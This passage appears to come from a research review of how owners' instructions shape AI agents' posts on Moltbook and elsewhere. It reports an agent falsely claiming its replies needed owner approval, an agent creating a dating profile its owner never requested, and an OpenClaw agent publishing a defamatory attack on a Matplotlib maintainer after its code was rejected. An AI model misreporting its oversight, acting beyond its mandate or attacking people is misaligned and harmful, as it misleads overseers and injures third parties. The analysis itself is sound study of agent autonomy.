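Six owners passed their agents a set of standard questions, including how the owner shaped the posts and what the agent decided for itself. The agents tended to answer that the owner set the direction and they chose the words. Owner I's agent described receiving "a direction and a lens, not a script". J's agent said that the strategy was fixed and the execution its own, and added that its philosophy was conviction rather than instruction.

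H's agent answered that it could not post replies on Moltbook without his approval, and that this approval made its agency possible. H told the researchers that no such step existed. The agent posted and replied automatically every three hours. Its persona file may have called for this safeguard, but nobody had built it. Without H's correction, a reader would have assumed that a person approved every reply.

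Owners can be wrong too, and usually nobody is in a position to correct them. Several things could go missing from their accounts:

- An owner may never have noticed that his assistant copied the forum's entry into its checklist, and would then describe regular visits as the agent's own habit.
- He may forget a passing remark that later became a post, especially when an interviewer asks months afterwards.
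- He may have written or edited posts himself. Moltbook keeps no record of this, as the researchers acknowledge.
- An owner who enjoys the idea of an independent agent has a reason to play down his part, and so does one whose agent has caused trouble.

The sample makes these problems worse. The typical agent in the full data was observed in only one week, so people who pasted the sign-up line and lost interest are missing from the sample. The researchers also told some owners that their agents had stood out, which may have encouraged them to talk about originality.

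### Whether people keep the posts varied

The paper's main claim is that agents' output narrows over time and that some people prevent this. The researchers used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and measured the average distance between the texts an account wrote in one week. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated Reddit posts have a distance of about 0.89. Among accounts observed for eight weeks, agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79.

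An agent's average fell by about 0.013 a week over its first four weeks. The decline appears in groups of agents that started on different dates, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the gap between agents and people. The evidence that agents became more like one another is much weaker. Of 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 8% became significantly more similar to the others and 14% became significantly more distinctive.

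The owners' influence is harder to establish. In the survey, 24 of the 35 owners with more varied agents chose originality as one of the three qualities by which they judged their agent, compared with 7 of the other 18. This fits the interviews, but owners may have come to value originality because their agents already wrote varied posts. The model, tools or information sources could also explain the variety. Among owners who had changed something, 13 of 33 with more varied agents had most recently changed one of these, compared with 1 of 17 with less varied agents. Being able to read more websites, for example, could give an agent more subjects whether or not its owner cared about originality.

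The interviews make it plausible that an agent that reads mostly other agents writes about agents, and that a standing instruction gives it something else to write about, such as C's slug biology or A's food prices. In those cases, the owner deserves much of the credit for posts that look unusually independent.

### Jack Luo's dating profile

Jack Luo told his OpenClaw agent to explore platforms for agents, and it made him a dating profile he had not asked for. Telling it to explore was a nudge if he meant it for one session, or a standing instruction if it went into the agent's files.

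Nothing Luo is known to have typed mentioned dating, so the agent seems to have chosen to create the profile itself. But joining a site is an ordinary way to explore it, and a site built for agents probably supplies sign-up instructions, as Moltbook does. If the agent filled in the profile because those instructions listed it as the next step, it was following a third party's text, and its own choices were to join the site on Luo's behalf and how to describe him. The case depends largely on Luo's word, because only he can say what he typed.

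### Three agents in *Autoreflection*

Lewis chose three early Moltbook agents because software had clearly sent many of their comments. Accurate descriptions of Moltbook in posts from its first days must have come from text in the models' context, because developers had finished training those models before the forum existed. The context holds the owner's files, the forum's files and other agents' posts, and it is unclear which of these supplied the information. Lewis works from posts and timestamps, without the owners' files or testimony, and so has to infer the instructions.

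**eudaemon_0** made 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. It posted two of the comments, 704 and 763 characters long, less than a millisecond apart. At the six visits a day that Moltbook first asked for, it would have had to post about 94 comments per visit, so somebody had probably set it to run more often. It wrote mostly about security and trust between agents. Lewis notes that it was building a security tool for agents for its owner, so the subject probably came from that task, whether or not he ever asked for a post about it.

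eudaemon_0 got its best-known idea from another agent, AI-Noon, which assisted a Muslim household in Singapore and had Sufi teachings in its setup. On 29 January, AI-Noon described *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge a report about the Prophet, as an early method of correcting errors in information. eudaemon_0 took up AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours and later popularized *isnād* as a way to check who had written and audited a skill. Other agents then used the word in 4,618 posts and comments, of which 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and 34 named AI-Noon. So one household's instructions probably influenced thousands of posts by assistants whose owners had never heard of that household.

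Of eudaemon_0's posts, a reply to AI-Noon is the most likely to have been its own choice. In it, the agent argued that a longer chain of narrators adds no proof if every narrator is the same scholar, and applied this to agents that share one language model. An owner is unlikely to have requested that argument in advance. The agent may also have written AI-Noon's ideas into its memory files, as Lewis concludes, but nobody has seen the files, and a long-running session or the agent's own public posts could also have preserved the ideas.

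**Ronin** published 522 posts and comments in about nine days, including at least ten bursts of three or more within two seconds. It claims to have founded a board for builders whose rules include "No metaphysics", and it treats memory loss as a matter of better file management. This consistent style suggests a persona file, though a model can also keep up a style by reading its own earlier posts. After hitting a usage limit on a model, it wrote that its owner's bank account restricts its thinking, and described a system it had built to switch keys when it hit a limit. The complaint may be the agent's own response to the limit. The owner, who was paying, could equally have asked for the key-switching system.

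**void_watcher** is the weakest case for an agent acting on its own initiative. It made 32 of its 34 recorded posts and comments within 8.3 hours. Its posts from 31 January alone total 71,685 characters and cover subjects from cosmology to an invented language for agents. Lewis argues convincingly that no person typed all this. But a person could have typed one request, such as "write essays on whatever interests you", or several more specific ones, and left the model to work overnight. The six sub-agents that designed the language, including a sceptic whose job was to kill the project, could also have come from a single prompt.

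The account's quick, specific replies to other agents are more likely to be the model's own work. In one, it accepted another agent's proposal for the next version of the language, but that version never appeared. The account stopped posting on 2 February, around the time Moltbook went offline and reset every key, so its owner may never have reconnected it.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

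MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent with the combative SOUL.md, offered Matplotlib a small speed improvement in answer to a request labelled as suitable for beginners. After Shambaugh closed the submission, the agent replied in February with a link to its blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). In *Two Hours of War*, on the same blog, the agent put the speed-up at 36% and claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code because it came from an AI agent (Rathbun, 2026).

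The attack appeared on a blog and GitHub instead of Moltbook, but it involved the same software and kinds of instruction, and the owner has given unusually detailed testimony. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh published the operator's message on his own blog, together with the SOUL.md, but the message's claims are unconfirmed because nobody has verified who the operator is.

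| Feature | Text behind it, by the operator's account | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Offering code to scientific projects | An order to find bugs, fix them and submit the changes | Standing instruction |
| Noticing replies on GitHub | Scheduled checks that the operator told the agent to create | Standing instruction |
| Blogging about the dispute | An order to blog often and document its dealings on GitHub | Standing instruction |
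| Replying without asking first | Short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me" | Repeated nudges |
| Combative tone | SOUL.md, including "Don't stand down" | Standing instruction, partly of unknown authorship |
| Attacking Shambaugh personally | None | Self-initiated choice, if the operator is telling the truth |

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says their only reaction was "you should act more professional". In the message as Shambaugh quotes it, the operator writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences mean the opposite, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

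Shambaugh gives odds of 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack post, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. His main evidence is the activity record in his earlier post, which shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He also points to the speed of the research, the typical AI phrasing in the attack and the operator's quite different style. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a person out to cause trouble.

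The record is strong evidence against a person doing all the work, but weaker evidence against the 20% scenario, in which the operator gave the order. Sending "write about him" takes a few seconds and would leave no trace on GitHub. The operator waited six days to come forward, did so anonymously and has an obvious reason to deny giving the order. The persona file matches a copy the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator may have controlled both.

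For the 5% scenario, Shambaugh cites an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This seems to be a misreading of Li, whose 54.8% figure was the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing.

The agent's statements are of little use as evidence. In a later comment, it said its operator had told it only after the incident to stop arguing with maintainers, which matches what the operator said. But the same comment gave the operator's name as MJ and added the agent's own username, as if the agent had deployed itself. Shambaugh calls the comment confused and advises against relying on it.

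If the operator's account is accurate, the agent decided on its own to attack Shambaugh. It published something about the rejection because it had orders to blog about its work and its dealings on GitHub. The operator had also told it repeatedly not to ask before responding. An instruction to show drafts to a person first would probably have given someone the chance to stop the post.
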